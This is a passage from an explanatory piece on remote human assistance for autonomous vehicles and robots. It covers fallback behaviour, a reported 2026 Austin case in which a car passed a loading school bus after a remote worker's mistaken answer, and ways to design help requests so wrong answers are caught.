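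Several companies told the senator's office that their cars typically pull off the road if the connection fails or becomes too slow. The senator's report objects that this assumes the car can reach a safe stop without the guidance it asked for. An engineer working on a robot arm has to choose a fallback that suits what the arm is holding. The arm could lower a closed carton to the floor, but setting down an open bag might spill the contents.

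The most serious limitation is that a remote worker sees only what the robot sends. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was loading students, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had stopped correctly at first. School Bus Fleet reports that after several other vehicles illegally passed the bus, the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No" and the car drove on, but nobody was hurt.

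Every company in the senator's inquiry said that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car followed such advice. These assurances are doubtful in general because a robot asks for help when it cannot judge the situation by itself, so it may be equally unable to judge the answer. It can still enforce limits that do not depend on the answer, such as braking for anything in its path, but these do not catch every bad answer, since a distance sensor cannot detect whether a bus's lights are flashing.

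How the robot asks can make a wrong answer less likely. If the car had stopped for a possible school bus, it could have required stronger evidence to drive on than to stay, such as a second worker's agreement or a short video of the lights. The storeroom robot could send its question with a picture of the carton's label and the force it measured when it nudged the carton. If the label is on the far side, the remote worker knows no more about the glass than the robot does, and the useful answer is to wait while someone in the building checks.
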